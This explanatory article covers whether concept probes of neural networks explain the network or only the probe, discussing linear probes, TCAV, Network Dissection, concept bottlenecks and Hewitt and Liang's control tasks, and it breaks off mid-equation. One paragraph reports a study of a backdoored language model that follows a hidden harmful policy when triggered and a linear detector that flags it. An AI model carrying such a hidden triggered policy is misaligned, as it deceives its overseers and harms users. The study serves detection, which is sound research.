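# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: do learned probes explain the model or only the probe?

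## What is a concept probe, and why might it explain only itself?

A concept probe is a small function that researchers train to predict a property people can name, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a picture contains stripes, from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers use probes because these numbers are hard to interpret directly. When a probe predicts the property well, they often conclude that the network has learned the property, or at least represents it. But the probe is also trained, on examples and labels that people chose, and its success may be due more to that training than to the network.

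### Activations and probes

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. An image classifier starts with pixel values and ends with a score for each class. A language model has an activation at every layer for each word or piece of a word, and ends by predicting the next one. Activations often have hundreds or thousands of entries, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them.

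Most methods for explaining a trained network through concepts share one form. A frozen network *f*, whose weights no longer change, turns an input *x* into an activation *h* = *f*(*x*), where *f* includes only the layers up to the one the researcher has picked. A second function *g*, the probe, is trained to turn *h* into a value for the concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, points out that the resulting score depends on the probe, the dataset used to train and test it, the network, and the data used to train the network. Papers still tend to present the score as a fact about the network.

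The simplest *g* is linear. For a yes-or-no concept it multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The answer is yes if *s* is above zero. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the answers match the labels as closely as possible, and it doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), who worked on image classifiers, named this kind of classifier a "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Belinkov traces the same idea in language research to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors.

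Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. ResNet-50 sorts images into a thousand classes, and they trained one probe per location in the network to predict the correct class. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, and the error fell almost steadily from there to 31% after the last block of layers.

That pattern arises because the layers change the form of the information, so that by the end a weighted sum is enough to extract the class. A layer cannot add information about the network's input. By the data processing inequality, if *Y* depends only on *X*, and *Z* only on *Y*, then *Z* carries at most as much information about *X* as *Y* does. Whatever the last layer reveals about the class was therefore already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference between form and amount with a photograph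 of a lion, printed as a picture and as hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but a person can recognize the lion much more easily in the picture.

The claim that "the concept is in the activation" therefore means very little until we specify what kind of function can extract it. A concept is decodable from an activation if some probe *of a stated kind* can predict it. A concept might be decodable by a small neural network but not by a linear probe, so the two probes would give different findings about the same layer.

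The probes described so far are supervised, meaning that people label every training example with the right answer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this limits probes to concepts someone has already thought of and can define well enough to label. An unsupervised probe learns its mapping from an objective that needs no labels. Contrast-Consistent Search, for example, looks for a direction in activation space along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to about one. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to reconstruct each activation from a few of them.

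Methods that don't use labels still need human work. Sharkey and colleagues note that Contrast-Consistent Search needs someone to construct pairs of clearly positive and clearly negative statements. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones into candidate concepts. The groups have no names, so a person has to inspect each one and decide what it is.

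### Decodable, learned in training, used

A probe accuracy of 87.8%, to take Belinkov's example, is hard to interpret. Belinkov shows that early papers described such results in terms of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of a representation, often without defining the words. Separating three claims removes much of the confusion.

The most modest claim is that the concept is decodable from *h*. Accuracy on held-out examples tests this directly, but it must be compared with a baseline. If 85% of the examples have the same label, a probe that ignores the activation and always gives that label will score 85%.

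A stronger claim is that the network came to make the concept available because it learned its task. A high probe score does not establish this, because probes can also score well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with most of the gain at the first nonlinear step. The pixels already contained the information needed to identify the digits, and a random transformation can spread inputs out in a way that makes them easier for a linear classifier to separate. Running the same probe on a randomised copy of the network has since become a standard comparison.

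The strongest claim is that the network uses the concept, meaning that its output depends on the part of the activation that carries the concept. Most people want this from an explanation, but it is the claim furthest from what the probe measures. The researcher trains *g* after *f* is finished, and the procedure doesn't check whether later layers use what *g* finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation touches. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so a network did not need to track it to learn the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's activations. To show that the network uses a concept, a researcher has to change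 the activation and see whether the output changes.

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which decodability may be enough. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt and then follows a hidden, harmful policy. They built a linear detector from contrasting pairs of short exchanges, such as one in which an assistant says it is doing something dangerous and one in which it denies this. The detector told triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it ranked the triggered input higher in more than 99% of random pairs. Such a detector can work as an alarm even if it tracks only a correlate of the harmful behaviour, provided the correlation holds in deployment. But the same result would offer only a hypothesis about why the model misbehaves.

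### Four words and two networks

A probe's perfect score can reveal almost nothing about the network. Imagine a network with a vocabulary of four words: "river", "bread", "arrive" and "forget". Its activation for each word is one-hot, meaning a vector with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe trained on these activations can tell the nouns from the verbs perfectly.

| Word | Activation | Weight if nouns are "yes" | Weight for an arbitrary labelling |
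|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| bread | (0, 1, 0, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| arrive | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | +1 |
| forget | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

With the constant *b* at zero, the sum *w* · *h* equals the weight for that word, so the weights (+1, +1, −1, −1) classify nouns and verbs without error. The weights (+1, −1, +1, −1) also make no errors on a labelling that groups "river" with "arrive" and "bread" with "forget", which corresponds to nothing in English. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide four words into yes and no, and the probe can learn all of them perfectly. If all the weights start at zero and *b* stays there, the probe learns the grammatical labelling no faster than the others, because each word trains its own weight independently and the error shrinks at the same rate whatever the labels.

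The probe got only word identity from the activation. It learned the grammar from labels that a person wrote, and stored it in *w*.

In a second network, the activation is a single number, +1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. A linear probe on this network also scores 100%, but it can produce only four of the sixteen labellings: nouns yes and verbs no, the reverse, everything yes, and everything no. No choice of weight and constant will separate "river" from "bread", because the network gives both the same activation. *h* already distinguishes nouns from verbs, so the probe adds little.

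The two networks have identical scores but should be described in opposite ways. They differ in what else the probe could have learned from the same activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used this idea to design a test with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

A new word would also show the difference. If we add "copper" to the vocabulary but leave it out of the probe's training set, the one-hot network gives it a fifth position. The probe's weight for that position stayed at zero during training, so the probe can only guess. In the other network, "copper" has activation +1, and the probe classifies it correctly the first time. Ordinary evaluations often miss this difference because test sentences mostly reuse words from the training set. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how a probe can learn that the vector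 for "walk" goes with the label "verb" and score well without using anything the network encodes about the word's role in a sentence.

Linear probes reduce this difficulty but do not remove it. Real activations are not one-hot, and a linear probe usually has too few weights to memorise a whole vocabulary, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. But Hewitt and Liang note that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn *any* task from it. Even a linear probe on *d* numbers can fit every possible labelling of *d* + 1 examples, unless the points are specially arranged. With a thousand-entry activation, it can therefore perfectly fit any labelling of about a thousand training examples. Testing on held-out examples will reveal a fit to pure noise, but not one that relies on an accidental pattern shared by the training and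 test sets.

Alain and Bengio anticipated part of this problem. Some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million features per picture, and they warned that a probe that overfits on so many would give "entirely meaningless" measurements. They gave their probes a random subset of the features. Hewitt and Liang went further and proposed comparing probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because craftspeople's results depend on their own abilities as well as on the material.

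### Where an explanation can come from, if not from the model

In the four-word example the labels and the probe's free weights did all the work. Other methods have other ways of arriving at a plausible concept without the network's help:

- The labels and the example set can supply it, because a probe will settle for anything that happens to separate the chosen examples, such as word frequency where the intended concept was part of speech.
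- The probe's capacity can supply it, when *g* is flexible enough to compute the concept for itself from other information in the activation.
- Structure already in the input can supply it, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where states from early in a model's written reasoning succeed more often than later ones when researchers transplant them, so that a probe could predict success from position alone.
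- The training objective can supply it, since an unsupervised probe that earns its reward for sparse or consistent answers may find such answers whether or not the network organises its activations that way.
- The language knowledge of a describing model can supply it, when a verbalizer (a language model that takes in another model's activation and writes about it) works out roughly what the input text was and then infers a sensible description from the text.

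Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found the last of these problems to be severe and common in existing verbalizers.

Each new method has raised much the same worry. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects the evidence. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in a brain scanner. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. The paper also reports its own experiment, which ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a well-known language model, with random weights. A probe on the activations could still predict, with some success, whether a sentence was favourable, presumably because random weights preserve a scrambled record of the words in it. The paper cites comparable results from random networks for sparse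 autoencoders, for methods that test causal hypotheses about a network's internals, and for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered.

Sentiment can be decoded from the random BERT, so the probe does detect something, but its score is not evidence that the network computes sentiment. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests probes against randomised networks, some findings disappear and others shrink considerably. Any difference that remains may reflect something the network learned in training. The paper considers it a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and a stricter significance test does not show which is right.

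## How do labelled examples become a concept explanation?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) turns example images into a number that describes how a concept affects a network's decisions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it so that people with little knowledge of machine learning could test any concept on a trained network, including concepts missing from its training labels. An ordinary probe shows only that a concept is decodable, while TCAV also measures how the network's output changes along the direction the probe found. This comes closer to showing that the network uses the concept, provided the direction represents it.

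### From a folder of images to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. She collects images of striped things and a set of random images, runs both through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), written *v*, is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length one. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images from a search engine.

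The analyst then turns to the layers after the chosen one. Let *F*(*h*) be the score these layers give the class "zebra" when the activation is *h*, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. She takes the activation of a zebra photograph and works out whether a tiny step along *v* would raise or lower the zebra score. The rate of change is the directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*F*(*h*) · *v*

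The gradient ∇*F*(*h*) lists how fast the zebra score changes with each entry of the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive. A TCAV score of 1 means a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for every zebra image, and a TCAV score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The activation has two entries, and the classifier has produced the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

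| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative along (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | (3, −2) | 0.2 | −2.0 |

Four of the five derivatives along (0.6, 0.8) are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score counts only the signs, so the slight effects in images 2 and 5 have as much weight as the large one in image 1. The last column uses the CAV (0, 1), which a different set of example images might have produced. Three of the five signs change and the score drops to 0.6, although the network is the same.

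The gradients differ between images because the later layers are nonlinear. If everything after the chosen layer were linear, all images would share one gradient and the score could only be 0 or 1.

### The test with random images

A classifier will produce a CAV from any two sets of images, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. A meaningful concept should give similar TCAV scores across the runs. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it does not. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the test removed a result in which "dotted" had seemed important for zebras at one layer. In every result that passed, "striped" was the most important of the textures.

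Passing the test shows that an effect is stable, but the effect may still be small. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would pass easily. The runs also share the same concept images, so if most of the striped photographs show grassland, all 500 CAVs can point partly towards grass, and the test will not detect this. Kim and colleagues often used images of related concepts instead of random ones, for example contrasting stripes with dotted and meshed textures. This removes what the textures have in common, but not accidental differences between the striped photographs and the others.

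The researchers also tested TCAV in an experiment where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it depended on the picture. The TCAV scores agreed with this measure. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the balance shifted with the share of wrong captions, and the TCAV scores shifted too. Fifty people who used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The result supports TCAV in a favourable case, since the researchers could vary picture and caption separately, which is harder to do with concepts such as stripes and grassland.

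### Labels for single neurons

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assigned concepts to individual neurons without training a probe. Each neuron in a convolutional image network produces a map of activations across the image. Bau and colleagues compared these maps with Broden, a dataset covering almost 1,200 concepts. They assembled it from several other datasets, in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel.

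For each neuron they find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset. They mark the regions above the threshold, enlarge the map to the size of the picture, and compare the marked region with the outline of every concept:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and both counts cover all the relevant images. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that value is above 0.04. This is a low threshold when the marked region and the concept are the same size. If each covers 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 is enough. Large concepts have more difficulty reaching it because the marked region is so small. A concept filling 10% of all pixels could not score much above 0.05 even if it contained every marked pixel. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the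 number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of the networks.

The method trains nothing, so it has no weights in which to store the labels. Bau and colleagues also tested whether any direction in activation space would match concepts as well as individual neurons do. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which they had trained to recognise scenes, and applied a random rotation, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and the network would make exactly the same predictions if its later weights were adjusted to compensate. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. The matches therefore depend on how this network arranges its information.

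The available labels still come from the dataset, Broden, so a neuron that responds to something nobody labelled there will get a poor label or none, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. They also asked people to judge the labels, using only neurons for which an earlier human description had been confirmed. Raters accepted 71% of the labels at the last convolutional layer and 37% at the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the human descriptions.

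### Predictions that pass through concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts in an image, such as "yellow belly", and then predicts the class, such as a bird species, from those concepts alone. Training one normally requires concept labels for every training image. A post-hoc concept bottleneck avoids this by starting with a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers train a small projection from the network's activations to concept scores, then a simple classifier from those scores to the classes. The concept labels come either from another dataset, such as Broden, or from a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a phrase.

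High accuracy on the final task does not show that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the trained projection with random numbers. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, bottlenecks with standard concept lists were about as accurate as random ones of the same size. With enough random projections, the final classifier can recover the original activation, so it does not need the supposed concepts. If the activations vary in only *m* independent directions, *m* random projections are generally enough to recover them exactly.

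Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the images of the final task. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it leaves out what the original network computes. They derive a condition under which machine-made labels produce faithful scores. For one concept, let δ be the machine's label minus the true label. Training on the machine's labels leads to the same projection as training on true ones if, for every entry of the activation, the average of δ times that entry is zero. This holds when the labels are right, and also when they are wrong at random, because the errors cancel out. It fails when the errors follow something visible in the activation, for example if the machine labels a boat wherever there is the texture of water.

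The test used synthetic pictures of single shapes in 36 classes, with every concept known. It compared the usual trained classifier with one that applies the rule that correctly maps true concepts to classes, and so can't compensate for wrong concept scores.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy of concept scores on the task | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
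| True labels, visually different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its scores don't show the failures that appear under the correct rule. Random noise did little harm, as the derivation predicts, but labels from the three vision models did a lot of harm. Grounding DINO, which locates objects named in a text, performed barely above chance under the correct rule. It often failed to detect concepts that were present, and its 0.85 in the second column may simply reflect that most concepts are absent from any one picture.

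Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best, with a correlation of 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, although it did worst under the correct rule. The correlation can't replace checking how large the errors are, and both need some true labels.

### One network, two sets of labelled images

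In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network with two datasets, changing only the labelled images. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both parts of Broden. The researchers applied three explanation methods to each dataset.

The simplest method predicts the network's output from the concepts people have labelled in the picture, and takes the concepts with the largest coefficients as the explanation. With labels from ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice-rink", while with labels from Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". "Dog" was also one of the main concepts for a cornfield when the labels came from Pascal.

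Network Dissection gave 60 of the 123 neurons compared very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. For example, it labelled neuron 239 a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A neuron can respond to several things, but in most of these cases the label from one dataset scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, so the two labels were probably not both right.

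For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal. The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept, one from each dataset, had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock" it was −0.024. They suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

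The two vectors may contradict each other less than they seem to, because classifiers can agree on most images even when their weights point in different directions. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, chose not to compare their probes by the similarity of their CAVs. But TCAV takes its derivative along the vector itself, so the difference in direction affects its result even if the two probes classify images alike.

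Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a problem with the choice of concepts. Their explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen-door", each of which was harder for a linear probe to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising these objects.

### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately trained faulty probes on the image classifier ResNet-50, for 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset. For each object, such as "horse", they first trained a normal probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 other horseless images that this probe wrongly marked as containing a horse. Finally, they trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary horseless images, so its training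 data contained no horses.

On new images, half of which contained the object, the normal probes were right 81% of the time and the misaligned probes 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

Some of that similarity comes from the design, because the normal probe selected the second probe's training images. A false alarm may also share real features with the object, as a cow shares legs and fur with a horse. Even so, a probe trained without any examples of its concept can score within seven points of a normal one, so the normal probe's 81% is weak evidence that its vector represents the concept. A control task would not detect this problem, because it tests for memorised labels, and these probes rely on patterns that carry over to new images.

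Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated images that activate the vectors strongly. The images for "car" contained vegetation and stretches of road, which became much fainter when the researchers subtracted the part of the normal vector that lay along the misaligned one. The "building" probes often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky. The researchers suggest that users miss such errors because they have named the concept in advance.

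### Changing only the probe

The way researchers train a probe can change an explanation even when the network and the images stay the same. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) studied heat maps rather than concept scores. A heat map shows which pixels contributed to a classification. They froze a network, trained a new final layer on its activations and explained the combined system's decisions. To score a heat map, they placed images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution fell inside the correct image.

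Training the final layer with the usual cross-entropy loss, which compares all classes at once, gave a score of 52% for a network called DINO. Training it with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class separately, gave 92%. The same change raised the score for CLIP from 19% to 51%. These figures are for one heat-map technique. Two other techniques improved consistently only on networks of a special design.

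The probe's depth also mattered. For DINO and another heat-map technique, a three-layer probe raised the score from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. This probe used B-cos layers, which are designed to be easier to interpret. Ordinary multilayer probes lowered the same score.

It is reasonable for an explanation of the combined system to depend on its last layer, and the mistake would be to credit the heat map to the frozen network alone. But Gairola and colleagues also constructed two probes that give identical probabilities for every image and yet scored 65.7% and 11.9%. Cross-entropy training uses probabilities of the form

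*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ₖ is the score for class *k*. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If we add one vector *u* to the weights of every class, each score rises by *u* · *h* and the predictions stay the same, but any method that reads the weights will give a different result.

The original TCAV has the same weakness. It differentiates the class score before conversion to a probability, so two networks with identical predictions can have different TCAV scores. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues differentiate the probability instead, which avoids this ambiguity.

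### When the weight vector is not the concept's direction

A classifier's weights separate two groups, and the direction that best separates them is often not the direction in which the concept varies. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014, and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues applied it to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022).

Another invented network has a two-entry activation. The second entry is the picture's brightness, +2 for bright and −2 for dark. The first entry is that brightness value plus 1 if the picture has stripes, or the value minus 1 if it has none.

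| Picture | Activation | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | (3, 2) | +1 |
| Striped, dark | (−1, −2) | +1 |
| Plain, bright | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Plain, dark | (−3, −2) | −1 |

Adding stripes to a picture changes only the first entry, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). But brightness affects the first entry more than stripes do, so classifying pictures by that entry alone, with a cut-off at zero, gets two of the four wrong. The weights (1, −1) get all four right and separate the groups by the widest margin. The second weight is −1 only to cancel brightness, not because stripes change the second entry.

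Suppose the network's score for some class is the first entry plus twice the second. Adding stripes to the plain, bright picture moves its activation from (1, 2) to (3, 2) and raises the class score from 5 to 7, so stripes count in favour of the class. The gradient is (1, 2) everywhere. The derivative along the classifier's CAV, (0.71, −0.71), is −0.71, so TCAV gives a score of 0, as if stripes counted against the class in every picture. The derivative along (1, 0) is 1, which gives a TCAV score of 1.

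Pahde and colleagues replace the weight vector with a pattern-based CAV. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference points along (1, 0), the correct direction. To test the method on real networks, they artificially inserted concepts into images, such as a timestamp on skin photographs, and took the resulting change in activation as the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to that direction than the classifiers' weight vectors were, though the classifiers were better at detecting the concept.

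Another experiment used synthetic birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wings or beak, with every other part chosen at random. A network that classifies these birds well must use that part. TCAV measured the greatest possible dependence on it in all three networks tested when it used pattern-based CAVs, but only in ResNet-18 when it used classifier weights.

The difference between averages doesn't remove features that correlate with the concept in the example set. If the striped pictures had been brighter on average, it would have pointed partly towards brightness. The two kinds of vector aren't always very different. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found them surprisingly similar in ResNet-50, and the images they generated from the two were usually indistinguishable. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept, and the pattern for methods that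 depend on the direction, such as TCAV.

### Checks that look beyond accuracy

Running an explanation on several datasets shows which parts of it stay the same. For some scenes, the top concept was the same with both ADE20k and Pascal: "bed" for a bedroom, "bicycle" for an indoor garage, and "tree" for a tree farm. Such agreement makes it less likely that the concept came from the peculiarities of one dataset, though both datasets may share a bias. Ramaswamy and colleagues also advise choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data. Konz and colleagues had a practical reason to do so, because their probes trained on Broden did not work well on images from ImageNet, the dataset used to train their networks.

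Schmalwasser and colleagues measure the mismatch without concept labels for the new task. They train a classifier on activations to distinguish the two image collections. The better it distinguishes them, the less the concept scores should carry over. On their synthetic images, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of accuracy.

A concept might also depend on a few unusual images in the network's own training data. Konz and colleagues estimated which training images mattered most to probes for "snake" and for a visual texture pattern. They removed the top 10,000, about 8% of the data, and retrained the networks. New probes were as accurate as before, so decodability was robust in these two cases. But the experiment used the same labelled examples for the probes throughout, so it couldn't detect bias in them.

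Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three groups of measures to test whether a probe has found the intended concept: hard accuracy, segmentation scores and augmentation robustness. The segmentation scores are possible because a linear probe's output is a sum over positions in the picture, so a researcher can see whether a car probe's positive contributions come from the car or the road. Probes did better on the measures when they used the same weights at every position or were trained to match the object's outline.

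Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested a "dog" vector on all 1,000 classes of ResNet-50, 117 of which are dog breeds. For every kind of probe, a step along the vector raised the probability of the dog classes about 70% of the time and that of most other classes about half the time. So even imperfect vectors captured something specific to dogs. But this difference between dog classes and other classes disappeared at several late layers, where a linear probe can normally still separate the concept well. The researchers therefore advise choosing the layer by how well the vector matches the concept rather than by the probe's accuracy.

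## Did the probe read the concept or learn it?

To test whether a probe reads a concept from the activations or learns it from its labels, researchers compare its score with the score of the same probe in a setting where it should find nothing. They create this setting by replacing the labels with random ones or the network with an untrained copy. Some critics argue that the question rests on a confusion, because a good enough probe would measure only the information in the network's input.

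### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang replaced the real labels with random ones. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. ELMo has two main layers on top of an embedding layer, which uses only the word's spelling. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its activation, using 45 tags such as "plural noun". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word appeared, in both the training and test sets. If they drew "adverb" for "river", it was labeled an adverb in every sentence.

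A probe can do well on this task only by recognising which word it has been given and remembering that word's tag. Its best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the earlier four-word example, a probe on the one-hot network can learn every labelling, so both accuracies are 100% and selectivity is zero. On the network whose activation is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, the probe also scores 100% on the real task. But it has to give both nouns the same label and both verbs the same label, so its best accuracy averages 75% over all 16 labellings. Selectivity is therefore 25 points, and it would approach 50 with a larger vocabulary.

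On ELMo's first layer, probes with nearly identical accuracy differed greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets the probe combine features nonlinearly. Adding one with 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random tags, so almost all of the extra capacity went into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. The linear probe was the most selective of the three, but it still learned 71.2% of the random tags, far more than it could have got by guessing.

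Hewitt and Liang also tried other ways of restraining a probe. The most popular method at the time was dropout, which switches off random units during training. It did not reliably make the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers more selective. Penalising large weights worked at some settings. So did training on fewer sentences, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions.

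When the more accurate probe is also less selective, selectivity doesn't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up. The two measures conflicted when the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control task randomly gave each word a fixed rule, which was to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe, the equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might reasonably choose the larger probe here, since the simpler one may miss some information about sentence structure.

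### Two layers change places

Earlier studies found that probes predict part of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and concluded that the first layer represents part of speech better. But probes on the second layer have higher selectivity. The table also includes an untrained network, which passes ELMo's word embeddings through layers with random weights.

| Activations, linear probe | Part of speech (%) | Selectivity | Implied control accuracy (%) |
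|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 75.7 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 65.2 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes use word identity as a clue to part of speech. The first layer is closer to the word embeddings, so word identity is easier to find there. A probe on the second layer has to rely more on something else to reach 96.6% accuracy. The comparison with untrained layers is a stronger reason to look at selectivity. The second layer's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than that of layers with random weights, but its accuracy is only 0.3 points higher. Accuracy alone could therefore suggest that the second layer encodes nothing about part of speech.

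This supports the idea that the second layer depends less on word identity, but it doesn't show that the layer represents grammar better. The subtraction also has a problem, because control accuracy depends both on the probe and on how easily the activations let it tell words apart. The same kind of probe learned 75.7%, 71.2% and 65.2% of the random tags on the three sets of activations.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a different kind of probe, which prompts the language model for the answer. The prompting probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same study had shown the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe. If that were right,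 the probe should learn those labels equally well from any representation.

### The objection from information theory

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the contrast between reading a concept and learning it. They start from a common informal description of probing, as finding out how much information an activation holds about a concept. Information theory has an exact measure for this. Let *T* be the part of speech and *R* the activation. The mutual information between them is

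*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

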